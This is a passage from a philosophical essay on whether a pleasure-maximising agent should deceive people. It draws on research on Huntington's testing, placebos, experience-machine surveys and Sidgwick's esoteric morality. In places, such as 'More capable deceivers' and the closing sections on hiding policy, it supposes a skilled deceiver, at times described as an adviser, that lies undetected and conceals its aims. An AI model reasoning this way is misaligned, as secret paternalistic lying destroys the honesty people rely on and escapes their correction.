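Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people at risk of Huntington's disease who had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. Only about 7 per cent took it over ten years, although the laboratory fee was 200 to 300 dollars. Doctors regularly examined the participants but did not tell them their conclusions, and the participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. The average estimate rose only from 40 to just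 over 50 per cent as the true chance rose towards 100 per cent. Among people whose symptoms made the doctors at least 99 per cent confident that they carried the gene, 11 per cent said there was no chance that they did.

They also behaved as though they were healthy. People who were unsure whether they had the gene retired at the same rate as people who knew they didn't, while people who knew they had it were more than twice as likely to retire.

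Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. A healthy future is worth 1 and a future with the disease 0. Someone who expects to be healthy also gets *a* from looking forward to it, but loses *w* if she plans for a healthy life and turns out to be ill. Suppose one woman skips the test and convinces herself that she is well, while another takes it. They end up equally well off unless they have the gene, in which case the untested woman gets *a* from happy anticipation that the other misses, and later loses *w* because of her bad plans. The illusion is therefore worth *p*(*a* − *w*), where *p* is the probability of having the gene. If *p* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.6, the illusion is worth 0.1 when *w* is 0.4 and −0.1 when *w* is 0.8.

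In this model, skipping the test helps the woman only because it lets her keep a false belief about her chances. If she skipped it but estimated her chances accurately, she would be worse off than if she had taken it, because she would have to plan without knowing the result and would get no extra hope in return.

The model may not be the whole explanation. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages parts of the brain that people need to notice their own impairments. Patients underestimate their own difficulties but can judge other people's accurately. Some remain unaware of symptoms even when they know from a test that they have the gene, which wouldn't happen if a test ended wishful thinking. The share of people who put their risk at zero was also highest among those with the most visible symptoms, whereas the model implies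 that this share should never rise with the risk.

Klinowski and Paulsen also describe a study of people who knew they carried the gene. Half of those who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first, and these people were less likely to report depression than those who did. This is some evidence that being unaware of symptoms spares people pain, but the disease could have affected both their awareness and their reports of their mood.

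Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in a Canadian testing programme for a year. The results raised the estimated risk for 37 of them, lowered it for 58 and left it unchanged for 40. The people with bad news were no more distressed at any point than they had been before the test. After twelve months, both they and the people with good news were less depressed and scored higher on well-being than the people whose risk hadn't changed.

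This counts against a gain from ignorance, and it fits the observation in *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease* that uncertainty is a source of anxiety and depression for people at risk. But all 135 people had wanted to know. Those in the group with no change had hoped for an answer and not got one, which must feel quite different from deciding never to ask. *Attitude towards prophylactic surgery and effects of genetic counselling in families* (2000), a study of inherited cancer risk, suggests that people who choose testing may be more robust to begin with, and Wiggins and colleagues also gave everyone counselling. For some people the news is devastating, according to *Predictive genetic testing for Huntington's disease*. People who want a result and people who don't may both be right about themselves, and a maximiser would do badly to withhold it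 from the first group or force it on the second.

### Spoilers and open placebos

In a 2011 study of story spoilers, which Ely and colleagues doubted, Jonathan Leavitt and Nicholas Christenfeld had 819 students read short stories, some with the ending given away beforehand. On average, the students liked the spoiled stories slightly more. In a 2015 experiment with 412 students, however, Benjamin Johnson and Judith Rosenbaum found that unspoiled stories were more fun and more suspenseful. Only the 2015 result, if it is right, shows a gain from ignorance. Neither experiment bears on false belief, since readers of a detective story know that the author is withholding something.

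Placebos look like a much better example of a useful lie. A patient takes a pill with no active ingredient, believes it is medicine and feels better. *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010) reports a three-week trial that tested whether the deception is necessary. Patients with irritable bowel syndrome took pills they knew were placebos, while a comparison group got no pills but had the same contact with staff.

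A later six-week trial randomly assigned 262 adults with the same condition to an open placebo, a double-blind placebo or no pill. ACRP's *Open-Label (Honest) Placebos May Work as Well as Double-Blind Placebos* (2021) reports that 69 per cent of those on the open placebo had a meaningful improvement, significantly more than in the group without pills. The open and double-blind placebos did equally well.

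But the double-blind patients hadn't exactly been lied to. *Genomic Effects Associated With Response to Placebo Treatment in a Randomized Trial* explains that the researchers gave a few participants peppermint oil so that the others could take a placebo without knowing which they had. The trial therefore compared knowing that a pill is a placebo with being unsure. It can't rule out that a doctor who said "this is a powerful new drug" would have got a stronger effect.

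Larger reviews don't settle the matter. *Open-label placebos* (Spille, Fendel and colleagues, 2023) combined 13 results from mostly healthy volunteers and found that open placebos improved how people said they felt by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. *The roles of expectation, comparator, administration route, and population* (Buergler, Sezer and colleagues, 2023) found benefits over no treatment in 25 trials with patients and 12 with healthy people. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 trials with 4,648 people, but it too compared open placebos with controls such as no treatment or a waiting list, and left out deceptive placebos. Participants in such trials know whether they have been given a pill, so those who get nothing may simply be reporting their disappointment.

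Open placebos still seem to depend on what people believe. Fendel and colleagues report that researchers usually tell patients that placebo effects are powerful and that the body responds to them automatically. Patients may benefit only if this explanation leads them to expect a benefit, but if they do benefit, the expectation was true. This evidence therefore shows no gain from ignorance or false belief, and a doctor who wants to prescribe a placebo has a good reason to try being honest first.

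### The paradox of hedonism

Mill noticed another way that thinking about the truth can spoil pleasure. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," he wrote in his autobiography, looking back on a period of depression. In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz (2021) defines the paradox as the idea that wanting only your own pleasure for its own sake prevents you from getting it.

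The explanation Dietz takes most seriously comes from Bishop Butler. On this account, pleasure involves getting what we want, so a person needs to want something besides pleasure. The chess player enjoys finding the mate because she wants to find it. If she cared about the position only as a means of enjoying herself, finding the mate would not satisfy a desire to find it, and she would have nothing to enjoy.

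Caring about other people's pleasure helps only a little. Someone who wanted nothing but pleasure, for herself and everyone else, could enjoy seeing her friends happy, but she would still take no pleasure in pizza or hiking for their own sake. Dietz argues that if her friends were all like her, none of them would have anything to be happy about.

A maximiser can discourage people from dwelling on their own pleasure without deceiving them. The friend at the chessboard has a reason not to ask the woman every five minutes whether she is having fun, but can direct her attention back to the board honestly. She can read Mill's warning, agree with it and set up the pieces. Sidgwick drew the same lesson and thought that people sensibly pursuing their own pleasure should keep that aim partly out of mind. Butler's explanation is about what people want, so someone can know everything about her own pleasure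 without losing it, as long as she also wants other things.

Dietz argues that a rational person who believes that something isn't desirable in itself will stop desiring it for its own sake. If so, anyone who becomes convinced that only pleasure is good in itself will lose her interest in chess for its own sake, and much of the pleasure she gets from it. Dietz treats this as an objection to hedonism, but a maximiser who remained a hedonist would have a reason to leave everyone else believing that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves, even though the maximiser thinks this is false.

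A hedonist can avoid this by rejecting the link between believing and desiring. People often want things that they don't think are valuable in themselves, such as a win for their football team, and a convinced hedonist may still want to solve chess problems. Butler's explanation also depends on a particular theory of pleasure. If pleasure is just a feeling, wanting only that feeling might make it harder to get, but it doesn't have to. In *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, Buscicchi (2021) concludes that the paradox is a contingent practical problem and doesn't undermine hedonism as a theory. He also rejects the political version of the paradox, in which governments that pursue happiness defeat their own purpose.

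The paradox is a problem only for the person whose pleasure is at stake. The friend can aim at the woman's pleasure while the woman aims at checkmate, without either interfering with the other. So it is slightly useful to have someone else look after your happiness, even if they never lie to you.

### More capable deceivers

Premise 5 is usually false for people as they are. Someone tempted to tell a kind lie tends to see the relief it brings today more clearly than the trouble it causes next year, so they will often do better by following a rule of honesty. But most of the harms that make lying the worse policy shrink as the liar becomes more skilled.

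The woman who had 100 chances to lie ended up at −50 with 80 per cent accuracy. At 90 per cent she would break even. At 95 per cent she would tell on average 9.5 of the good lies and 4.5 of the bad ones, for a total of 47.5 − 22.5 = 25, so following the blanket rule would leave her worse off. Lowering the risk of exposure can also change the result. If the unfaithful husband could cut the monthly risk for each of his five stories from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss would fall from about 25 units to 2.5, well below the 8 he gains from the lie.

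A capable deceiver could also protect people from their own mistakes, and the better the protection, the larger the false belief that would maximise their pleasure. Brunnermeier and Parker's optimist loses pleasure from her optimism only through the decisions it leads to. If someone quietly halved the damage from those decisions, the loss would be 1.25*b*² instead of 2.5*b*². Her best overestimate would double to 0.4 and her net gain would double to 0.2.

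Trust may be the exception. People who know that an adviser lies whenever a lie would please them have a reason to doubt everything comforting it tells them, even though they would never catch it lying. The better the adviser is at lying, the less its clean record proves. Its lies would stay effective only if people didn't know how well it could lie, or didn't know what it was aiming at.

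## Whether pleasure in a falsehood is worth less

Suppose nobody catches the liar, something protects the victim from the consequences of her mistakes, and people still trust each other. Premise 5 then holds, and a hedonist has no lost pleasure to count against the lie. Anyone who still thinks the victim has lost something has to reject or amend premise 1, which says that only pleasure is good in itself.

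### Hedonists who see no loss

Some hedonists hold that a happily deceived person lacks nothing. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, defends the most basic version of the view, on which one could in principle calculate how good a life is for the person living it by adding up her pleasures and subtracting her pains. He tries to show that rival theories are no more plausible, then counts its simplicity as a tiebreaker, though he doesn't claim to prove the view beyond reasonable doubt.

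Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, addresses a harder version of Nozick's experience machine. A woman called P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is kind and brave, runs her own life and enjoys all of it. Q is connected to the machine from birth and has exactly the same experiences, copied from P. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the women living them. Crisp expects most people to recoil from that implication, and he tries to explain their reaction without supposing that Q has missed anything.

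His most persuasive explanation is that truth is usually useful. People who care about knowledge and real achievement tend to enjoy both the effort and the result, and they often enjoy themselves more than people who aim at enjoyment, because of the paradox of hedonism. Caring about the truth is therefore a good rule of thumb for having a pleasant life. We may apply the rule to Q out of habit, even though her case leaves out everything that made it useful.

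Crisp also suspects that our respect for achievement has dubious origins. Hunter-gatherers presumably gave their most successful members more food and status, so people may have learned to prize success for what it brought. He is less suspicious of pleasure because people everywhere have sought it, whereas some cultures care little for individual accomplishment. But its universal appeal shows only how deeply people are attached to pleasure, not that it is the only thing worth having. Natural selection presumably gave us our taste for pleasure too.

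Other replies try to show that Nozick's goods are minor or confused. Crisp asks what writing *War and Peace* amounts to beside creating the universe, and whether Einstein's physics would seem so valuable if we were all as clever as he was. He adds that P may be no more autonomous than Q if nobody has free will. These arguments may well lower our opinion of achievement and autonomy, but they hardly affect the objection to false belief, because Q's belief that she has written a novel is false even if writing novels is trivial.

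### Surveys on the experience machine

Critics of Nozick also suggest that people may refuse to enter the machine because they are attached to their current lives, doubt that the machine would work, or worry about the people they would leave behind. Surveys can test these explanations better than they can test one about hunter-gatherers.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version of the story to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. Many of their reasons had nothing to do with truth. About a third of those who refused ignored some condition of the story, such as that the machine works perfectly, and 9 per cent said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing. Others mentioned their responsibilities, although Nozick had stipulated that everyone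 else could plug in too.

In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2019) found that professional philosophers were no better than other people at imagining the scenario as described. Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46 per cent failed to do so, compared with 39 per cent of other people. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent than other people's across versions of the scenario.

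To test for attachment to the status quo, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. Only 24 students received each version. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half still chose to stay. When students were told only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay. Basil Smith later ran a similar version on a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

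If people refused Nozick's machine because they valued reality, most of them should also have wanted to leave it once they were inside. De Brigard attributes the refusal to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds aversion to risk as an explanation and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences.

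His reversed cases are weaker evidence than they look. Few people who value the truth would choose prison for its sake. In the other versions, the students had to give up everyone they knew, or thought they knew. The bias that favoured reality in Nozick's story now favours the machine, so these results are distorted too. With 24 people in a group, chance alone can easily move a result of 50 per cent by 20 points either way.

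Weijers therefore tried to remove the bias entirely. He asked students to advise a stranger, Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Of the roughly 80 students who read this version, 55 per cent thought the machine was the better choice for him, compared with the 16 per cent who chose it for themselves in Nozick's version. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes about 16 points of the difference to removing distractions from the story, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and the last 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between machine and reality.

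The 2018 slides also report two newer surveys of American adults, recruited online. Of 140 people offered a much more enjoyable life in a machine, 42 per cent thought they should accept. When Weijers told a second group of 101 people that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, the share was 68 per cent.

Many people therefore value reality partly for the company of those they love. Weijers considers the results bad news for critics of hedonism, but this result is awkward for hedonists too. Participants in both groups knew that the machine would supply improved versions of their favourite people. Anyone who chose to stay outside for the sake of the real people wanted more than the experience of being with them.

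In a survey by Hindriks and Douven (2018), 29 per cent of respondents said they would enter Nozick's machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that made them feel just as good. The pill changes a person's mood but not her view of the world, so one explanation is that people object more to the illusion than to the artificial pleasure. They may also find pills less alarming than electrodes. Because the pill differs from the machine in both ways, the survey can't separate these explanations.

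### What people choose when the pleasure is equal

In most of these surveys, the machine offers more pleasure than reality. A person can think that truth matters in itself and still enter because she thinks so much extra pleasure matters more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that many people hold this kind of view. That would explain why more of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

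Rowland rewrote Boris's choice between reality and the machine so that both lives would be equally happy and long. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that Boris should choose reality. Judging by their explanations, seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The form had no box for saying that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference would have split about evenly, and that only one of the 73 wrote that Boris might as well toss a coin. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe a more serious difficulty, which they call the freebie problem, in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*. If two options are identical except that one includes something extra, people will take the extra even if they doubt that it is worth anything.

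Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true, but sees a 1 per cent chance that living in reality is worth 10 units. Reality then has an expected advantage of 0.1 units, and she gives up no pleasure by choosing it, so she should. For this reason, Buscicchi rejects the comparison of identical lives as an argument against hedonism. But most of the people who chose reality explained that it matters in itself, which doesn't sound like hedging against a 1 per cent doubt.

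Other evidence doesn't involve a machine. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino had participants make choices for someone whose beliefs differed from the truth. In judging that person's welfare, 42 per cent of participants went by the facts alone, 22 per cent by the person's beliefs alone, and 29 per cent by both. So at least 71 per cent gave some weight to the facts, and at least 51 per cent gave some to beliefs.

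These percentages can't settle what is valuable. Most people want to be rich, but that doesn't mean those who don't are mistaken. If nearly everyone cares about reality for its own sake, that may be because reality is valuable for its own sake, or because of the habit that Crisp describes. And if the students refused the machine because of a bias against change, their refusal isn't evidence for or against hedonism.

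The surveys suggest how much weight people give to the truth. Suppose someone counts a pleasure in something false at a fraction *w* of what it would be worth if it were true and, for simplicity, that all the machine's pleasures are of this kind. She should enter a machine that offers ten times as much pleasure as reality if *w* is above 0.1, and stay out of one that offers the same amount if *w* is below 1. With a weight of 0.5, she would send Boris into Weijers's very enjoyable machine and keep him out of Rowland's, which is how a majority answered each survey.

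### Feldman's discount

Fred Feldman proposed a theory of this kind, called truth-adjusted intrinsic attitudinal hedonism, in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). Attitudinal pleasures, such as being pleased that one has solved a problem, are still what makes a life go well. The value of each pleasure depends on its strength, its duration and whether its object is true, and a pleasure in something false is worth less. Feldman can therefore say that the deceived businessman has a worse life than his undeceived counterpart, even though the two men feel the same.

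How much this restrains a maximiser depends on the size of the discount. Suppose the chess player could get 100 units of pleasure from a false discovery or 8 from a true one. At a weight of 0.1, the false discovery is worth 10, so a maximiser would still choose it, as it would at any weight above 0.08. At a weight of 0.01, the false discovery is worth only 1, but a maximiser that could make it feel a thousand times better than the true one would still prefer it. Only a weight of zero would always rule out the false discovery, because at any higher weight a sufficiently capable maximiser could make it pleasurable enough to outweigh the true one.

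Even giving false pleasure a weight of zero doesn't rule out comforting lies, because they can also prevent pain. In the earlier example, believing her husband faithful gave the wife 10 units, ignorance gave her 2 and the truth −20. At a weight of 0.1, her false belief is worth 1, so a maximiser would rather leave her ignorant. But suppose she asks him point-blank, and any hesitation would reveal the truth. At a weight of zero, a lie is then worth 0 and the truth −20. The truth would be the better option only if the weight were below −2, meaning that each unit of false pleasure counted as more than two units of harm.

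The discount applies to pleasure in falsehoods, but a deceived person also enjoys many things that are true. Fred, the secret believer, still gives Jenny real arguments about religion. Suppose an evening with him brings her 10 units of pleasure, 8 from the arguments and 2 from thinking she has an ally. Giving the second part a weight of 0.1 lowers the total only to 8.2. The evening keeps most of its value even though Fred deceives her throughout.

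Bodily pleasures are not discounted, since for Feldman their object is a sensation the person really has. The glow from a pill therefore counts in full, unless it comes with a belief that she has discovered something. A maximiser that accepted Feldman's theory would tell fewer lies than a plain hedonic maximiser and might use electrodes more.

It would also have a new reason to make pleasant beliefs true. In the earlier example, the woman gained an extra 4 units from believing she was the first to solve a problem. If pleasure in a falsehood has a weight of 0.1, hiding the earlier solvers adds only 0.4. If her friend composes a new problem for her, she really is the first to solve it, and the extra 4 units count in full. A plain hedonic maximiser would have no reason to prefer composing a new problem, which takes more work, unless she was likely to find out about the earlier solvers.

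Whether Feldman's theory is still hedonism depends on Crisp's distinction between listing what is good for people and explaining what makes those things good. Feldman lists only pleasures, so his list is hedonist. But Crisp says a hedonist must also hold that pleasures are good only because they are pleasurable, and on Feldman's theory, truth accounts for part of their value.

Mill faced a similar difficulty when he ranked reading poetry above simpler pleasures. If the higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasurable, they need no special rank, and if they are better because they are noble, nobility has value apart from pleasure. Crisp answers for Mill that a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* enjoys its wit and syntax, so the qualities that make the book better also increase her enjoyment. This answer doesn't work for truth, because a believed lie can feel exactly like the truth.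 If the truth is worth more, the difference must come from something other than enjoyment.

Feldman can reply that truth adds value to a life only by multiplying the value of a pleasure, so a truth that gives nobody any pleasure adds nothing. His theory therefore differs from the view that knowledge is good by itself. But it also differs from the hedonic maximiser's view, which ignores whether a pleasure's object is true.

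### Wanting the truth

Many people who object to being deceived would say that they don't want to be, without appealing to a theory of false pleasure. Parfit argued in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* that Preference-Hedonism can't give this desire proper weight, because it counts only preferences about what we can notice in our own minds. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. Unlike plain hedonism, Preference-Hedonism implies that he was better off as he was. It would therefore forbid drugging him into bliss, but it would still allow any lie that left his thinking clear.

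On the Success Theory, a person's preferences about her own life affect how well it goes, even if she can't detect whether they are fulfilled. Parfit imagines a parent who lives in exile and will never hear from his children again. If their lives go wrong because he brought them up badly, his own life has gone worse, since he wanted to be a good parent. But if an avalanche kills one of them, on this theory that isn't bad for the parent, because his wish that the child live isn't about his own life.

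Suppose someone falsely tells the exile that all his children are thriving. Under the Success Theory, the lie is bad for him only to the extent that he wants not to be deceived. A false discovery is worse, because the chess player wanted to solve the problem and hasn't. The theory favours openly withholding the solution from her, since she wants to find it herself and would be annoyed if anyone told her. It gives no general verdict on comforting falsehoods. For people at risk of Huntington's disease, the answer depends on whether they want to know.

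A maximiser of success could, however, change people's desires instead of their beliefs. Parfit describes an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. The addict wakes every morning with an intense desire for an injection and always has one to hand. If we add up all her fulfilled desires, the addiction improves her life, although she never wanted to be addicted and always regrets it. By the same reasoning, a maximiser could weaken someone's wish for the truth, or outweigh it with cravings that are easy to satisfy.

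Parfit prefers a version of the preference theory of well-being that counts only preferences about one's life as a whole, or about some large part of it. On this version, an addictive drug makes someone worse off if she would rather not be an addict. Hedonists have less room to object to changing what someone wants. Crisp accepts that if an angel made you want an oyster's mild pleasures strongly enough, a long life as an oyster could be better for you than the life of Haydn.

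In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), Wayne Sumner says he thinks that a person's welfare consists in being happy with her life, so long as her happiness is informed and her values are her own. A fact she doesn't know matters only if learning it would change how she feels about her life, and how much it matters is up to her. A woman who learns that her lover was using her may decide that their months together were worthless, or she may say that she had a wonderful time and doesn't regret it.

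Sumner's condition resembles the earlier test of whether a pleasure would survive disclosure, but for Sumner the result matters even if the person never learns the truth. Openly withheld solutions pass again. A false discovery fails for almost anyone who cares about having solved the problem. The requirement that a person's values be her own is meant to stop a maximiser from training her not to mind being deceived.

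Sumner's theory is less clear about lies that prevent pain. If uninformed happiness simply counts for nothing, lying to the wife still spares her 20 units of misery. If we should instead count how she would feel if she knew, she is already that badly off and the lie spares her nothing. The theory protects people from comforting lies only on the second reading, which has the odd result that a woman who feels happy all her life might be doing as badly as one who is miserable throughout.

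### Knowledge as a good in itself

On the Success Theory, being deceived is bad for a person because she doesn't want it. Parfit contrasts this with Objective List Theories, on which people don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them. A typical list includes knowledge among the good things, and being betrayed, manipulated or deceived among the bad ones. If she stops minding deception and would happily live among flatterers, being deceived by them is no longer bad for her on the Success Theory, but it still is on a theory with such a list.

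Counting knowledge as good and counting deception as bad have different consequences. Openly withholding a puzzle's solution deprives the solver of knowledge without deceiving or manipulating her, so only the value of knowledge counts against it. A widow who has come to believe on her own that her husband never lied to her may be mistaken, but nobody is deceiving her now. Her friends can leave her comforting belief alone if only deception is bad, but they have some reason to correct any mistake if knowledge is good.

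Hedonists answer such lists by imagining the listed goods without pleasure, as Heathwood did. Crisp's example is R, who writes P's novel and makes P's discoveries but enjoys none of it. Parfit objects that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, so R's life might be worth little because it lacks pleasure, and Q's because it lacks everything else. He suggests, without quite endorsing the view, that what is good for people is to know things, love one another and appreciate beauty while strongly wanting to do so.

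Suppose P has 10 units of pleasure and 10 of knowledge, while Q has only the pleasure and R only the knowledge. A hedonist gives P 10, Q 10 and R 0. Adding the two goods gives 20, 10 and 10. On Parfit's composite view, P's life is worth a great deal and the other two are worth little or nothing. Only that view fits both common reactions, that Q has missed something and that R's achievements do her little good. This is some evidence for it, though Crisp would say that our reaction to Q is the one to distrust.

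| View | Openly withheld solution | False discovery | Comforting falsehood | Still hedonism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hedonism | Good if she enjoys it | As good as a true one that feels the same | Good if it costs no pleasure later | Yes |
| Truth-adjusted hedonism | Good, at full value | Worth a fraction of a true one | Worth a fraction, but better than a painful truth | In what it lists as good, but not in why |
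| Preference-Hedonism | Good if she prefers the experience | As good as a true one she would like equally | Good, even if she hates being deceived | Yes, if "pleasure" means any experience she wants |
| Success Theory | Good if she wants to find the answer herself | Bad, because she wanted to solve it | Depends on how much she wants the truth | No |
| Informed happiness | Good | Worthless if the truth would spoil it | Worthless if the truth would spoil it | No |
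| Pleasure and knowledge added together | Good if the pleasure outweighs the missing knowledge | Worth its pleasure only | Good if the comfort outweighs the missing knowledge | No |
| Pleasure and knowledge only in combination | Good if she enjoys what she finds out | Worth little or nothing | Worth little, except for the pain it prevents | No |

Maximising only knowledge instead of pleasure would be bad for anyone who likes puzzles. A maximiser of knowledge would tell the chess player the solution at once, because she might never work it out herself. It would also tell readers of detective novels who the murderer is before they started reading.

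If pleasure counts as well, the friend at the chessboard can sometimes keep quiet. In the original example, hearing the answer was worth 2 units to the woman and silence was worth 13*p* − 3, where *p* is the probability that she solves the problem. If knowing the solution is worth a further *K* units, however she learns it, her friend should tell her when *K*(1 − *p*) is more than 13*p* − 5. If she has an 80 per cent chance of solving it, the knowledge must be worth more than 27 units to justify telling her, but at 50 per cent it need only be worth more than 3.

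A defender of knowledge might say that someone who works out the solution to a puzzle learns more than someone who is told it. She comes to understand why the other moves fail, and she may solve the next problem faster. Teachers give this reason for keeping the answers at the back of the book, and it would give even a pure maximiser of knowledge some reason to wait before telling her the solution. The maximiser would also need to decide which knowledge matters. Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass on various lawns, and if every truth counted equally, this would be a very good way to gain knowledge.

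A maximiser of knowledge would not always be honest either. Psychologists sometimes mislead their subjects about the purpose of an experiment, because the subjects would behave differently if they knew it. If deceiving one subject for an hour gives a thousand readers a true belief, a maximiser of knowledge has the same reason to deceive as a hedonic maximiser has when a lie brings more pleasure than the truth.

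## Whether a hedonic maximiser must hide its own policy

A hedonic maximiser that deceives people to increase their pleasure has to keep hiding that policy from them, just as a psychologist can't tell her subjects that she is about to mislead them. If a doctor tells all her patients that they are healthy, for instance, she comforts only those who don't know that she says this to everyone.

Most patients are unsure what kind of doctor they have. Suppose one with an even chance of being healthy thinks there is a probability *q* that her doctor says "healthy" to everyone, and that otherwise the doctor tells the truth. When she hears the good news, she should put her chance of being healthy at 1/(1 + *q*). If her pleasure is the square root of that chance, as in the earlier example, suspicion lowers it like this:

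| Suspicion, *q* | Her confidence that she is healthy | Her pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A lying doctor therefore gains up to 0.29 per patient by hiding the policy, and would still gain if patients were a little suspicious. Promising never to lie wouldn't help much, because an honest doctor and a liar would both make that promise.

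A maximiser may have to hide its aim as well as its policy, because anyone who knows that the doctor cares only about pleasure can work out the doctor's policy. The friend at the chessboard does not have this problem, because she only withholds a solution and does not need anyone to believe something false.

### Sidgwick's secret

A utilitarian, as Sidgwick uses the term, is a human hedonic maximiser who counts everyone's pleasure. In *Methods of Ethics*, he asks when such a person may break a generally useful rule. He begins with a lie that could be permitted openly, a false answer to someone who asks how you voted in a secret ballot. If everyone knew that people may lie about this, nobody would trust what others said about their votes, so the votes would stay secret, as the ballot is meant to ensure. The lie only has to keep the questioner ignorant, so it doesn't have to be believed, as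 a comforting lie does.

Other exceptions are harmless only while few people make them. Sidgwick's example is celibacy, which would be a disaster if everyone chose it. Society can openly permit it because people want to marry whether or not they think they ought to. Reluctance to lie is different because it depends on the conviction that lying is wrong. If everyone agreed that a person may lie as long as most others are honest, that conviction would fade and the others would stop being honest. Someone who relies on this exception therefore has to keep quiet about it.

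Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to recommend in private what it would be wrong to advocate in public, and right to do in perfect secrecy what it would be wrong to recommend even in private. He considers it useful that most people think secrecy can't make a bad act good. He therefore concludes that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric", where an esoteric morality is one meant only for a few. He adds that it may even be best if most people reject some of his conclusions, or keep away from utilitarianism altogether.

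He published all this in a book that anyone could buy. In 1987 the philosopher William Lycan joked about this difficulty, writing that he firmly believed in a form of utilitarianism but that "the sacred principle of utility itself forbids my telling you this". The web page *esoteric morality* quotes the remark.

Sidgwick thought that secret exceptions to a useful rule were very rarely justified. A conscientious person can seldom be sure that her exception won't weaken the rule, and concealment usually damages her own habit of telling the truth. These are good reasons for people to be careful, but they would matter less to a maximiser that could predict the effects of its lies and had no such habit to damage.

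### The objections of Williams and Rawls

The philosopher Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013) illustrate the name with white administrators in cane chairs, debating how best to rule people they never consult. Their paper, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, is the Polish translation of their *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010).

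One complaint against the administrators is that they will rule badly, because they will tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone, and no outsider can correct them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick, but they accept this as a strong reason for openness. The same problem counts against a secret maximiser. The person with 100 chances to tell a kind lie needed 90 per cent accuracy to break even, and she can't improve by asking people which of her lies did them good.

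Williams's phrase also suggests that such rule would be objectionable even if the governors ruled well. A theory of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit explains why. For Pettit, a servant with a kindly master is still dominated, and so unfree, because nothing forces the master to use his power in the servant's interests. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) replies that a secret morality might serve people's common interests, and that Pettit's theory would then seem to allow it. This seems too quick, because Pettit asks whether anything *forces* the powerful to serve those interests, and people can't force a change in a policy they have never heard of. But a hedonist can accept that a secret maximiser dominates people and still deny that domination is bad in itself.

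Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, looks for an objection that utilitarians can't dismiss in this way. Under every moral theory, people must live with certain benefits and burdens, and those who live with them usually know best how great they are. Cholbi's examples are childbirth, watching a companion die in combat and seeing one's home destroyed. A theorist who keeps people out of the discussion therefore lacks evidence needed to justify the theory, whatever its values.

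A hedonic maximiser needs to know how people feel. It can ask a woman whether she is happy without telling her why it wants to know, and on a hedonist's view her feelings are all it needs to learn from her. But if it seriously asked how upset she would be to discover that it had been lying to her, the question might put her on guard.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), requires people choosing moral principles to suppose that everyone will know the principles and know that everyone else accepts them. Eggleston distinguishes this from two weaker requirements. The first is that a theory must never imply that *some* people ought not to accept it. The second, which is the weakest, is that a theory must never imply that *everyone* ought not to accept it. A maximiser that keeps its patients from learning its aims violates Rawls's requirement and the first of Eggleston's two. It could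 meet the second if the maximiser itself continued to believe the theory.

Eggleston thinks that even the weakest version of the requirement is unjustified. Teaching a theory affects how happy people are, so a utilitarian will judge it by its results, like any other act. Anyone who demands openness whatever the results is assuming that utilitarianism is false. Rawls calls the requirement reasonable but doesn't claim that it follows from the meaning of "morality", so a hedonist can answer that it doesn't seem reasonable to her.

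Eggleston also argues that almost every moral theory violates the requirement. Suppose someone can prevent a catastrophe only by doing something that will make everyone abandon the morality they live by. Any theory that obliges her to prevent the catastrophe violates the requirement. Even Kant's theory violates it in a strange case where the only alternative to lying is an act that causes all rational beings to give up his theory.

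Eggleston's strange cases defeat the requirement that a moral theory always be fit for publication. But people are unlikely to meet such cases, whereas a doctor who comforts patients with lies has to hide the policy every working day. One could require only that a moral theory be fit for publication in ordinary life. Kant's theory would meet this weaker requirement, but the doctor's would not. A hedonist would still want to know why publication matters apart from its effects.

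### The defence of secrecy

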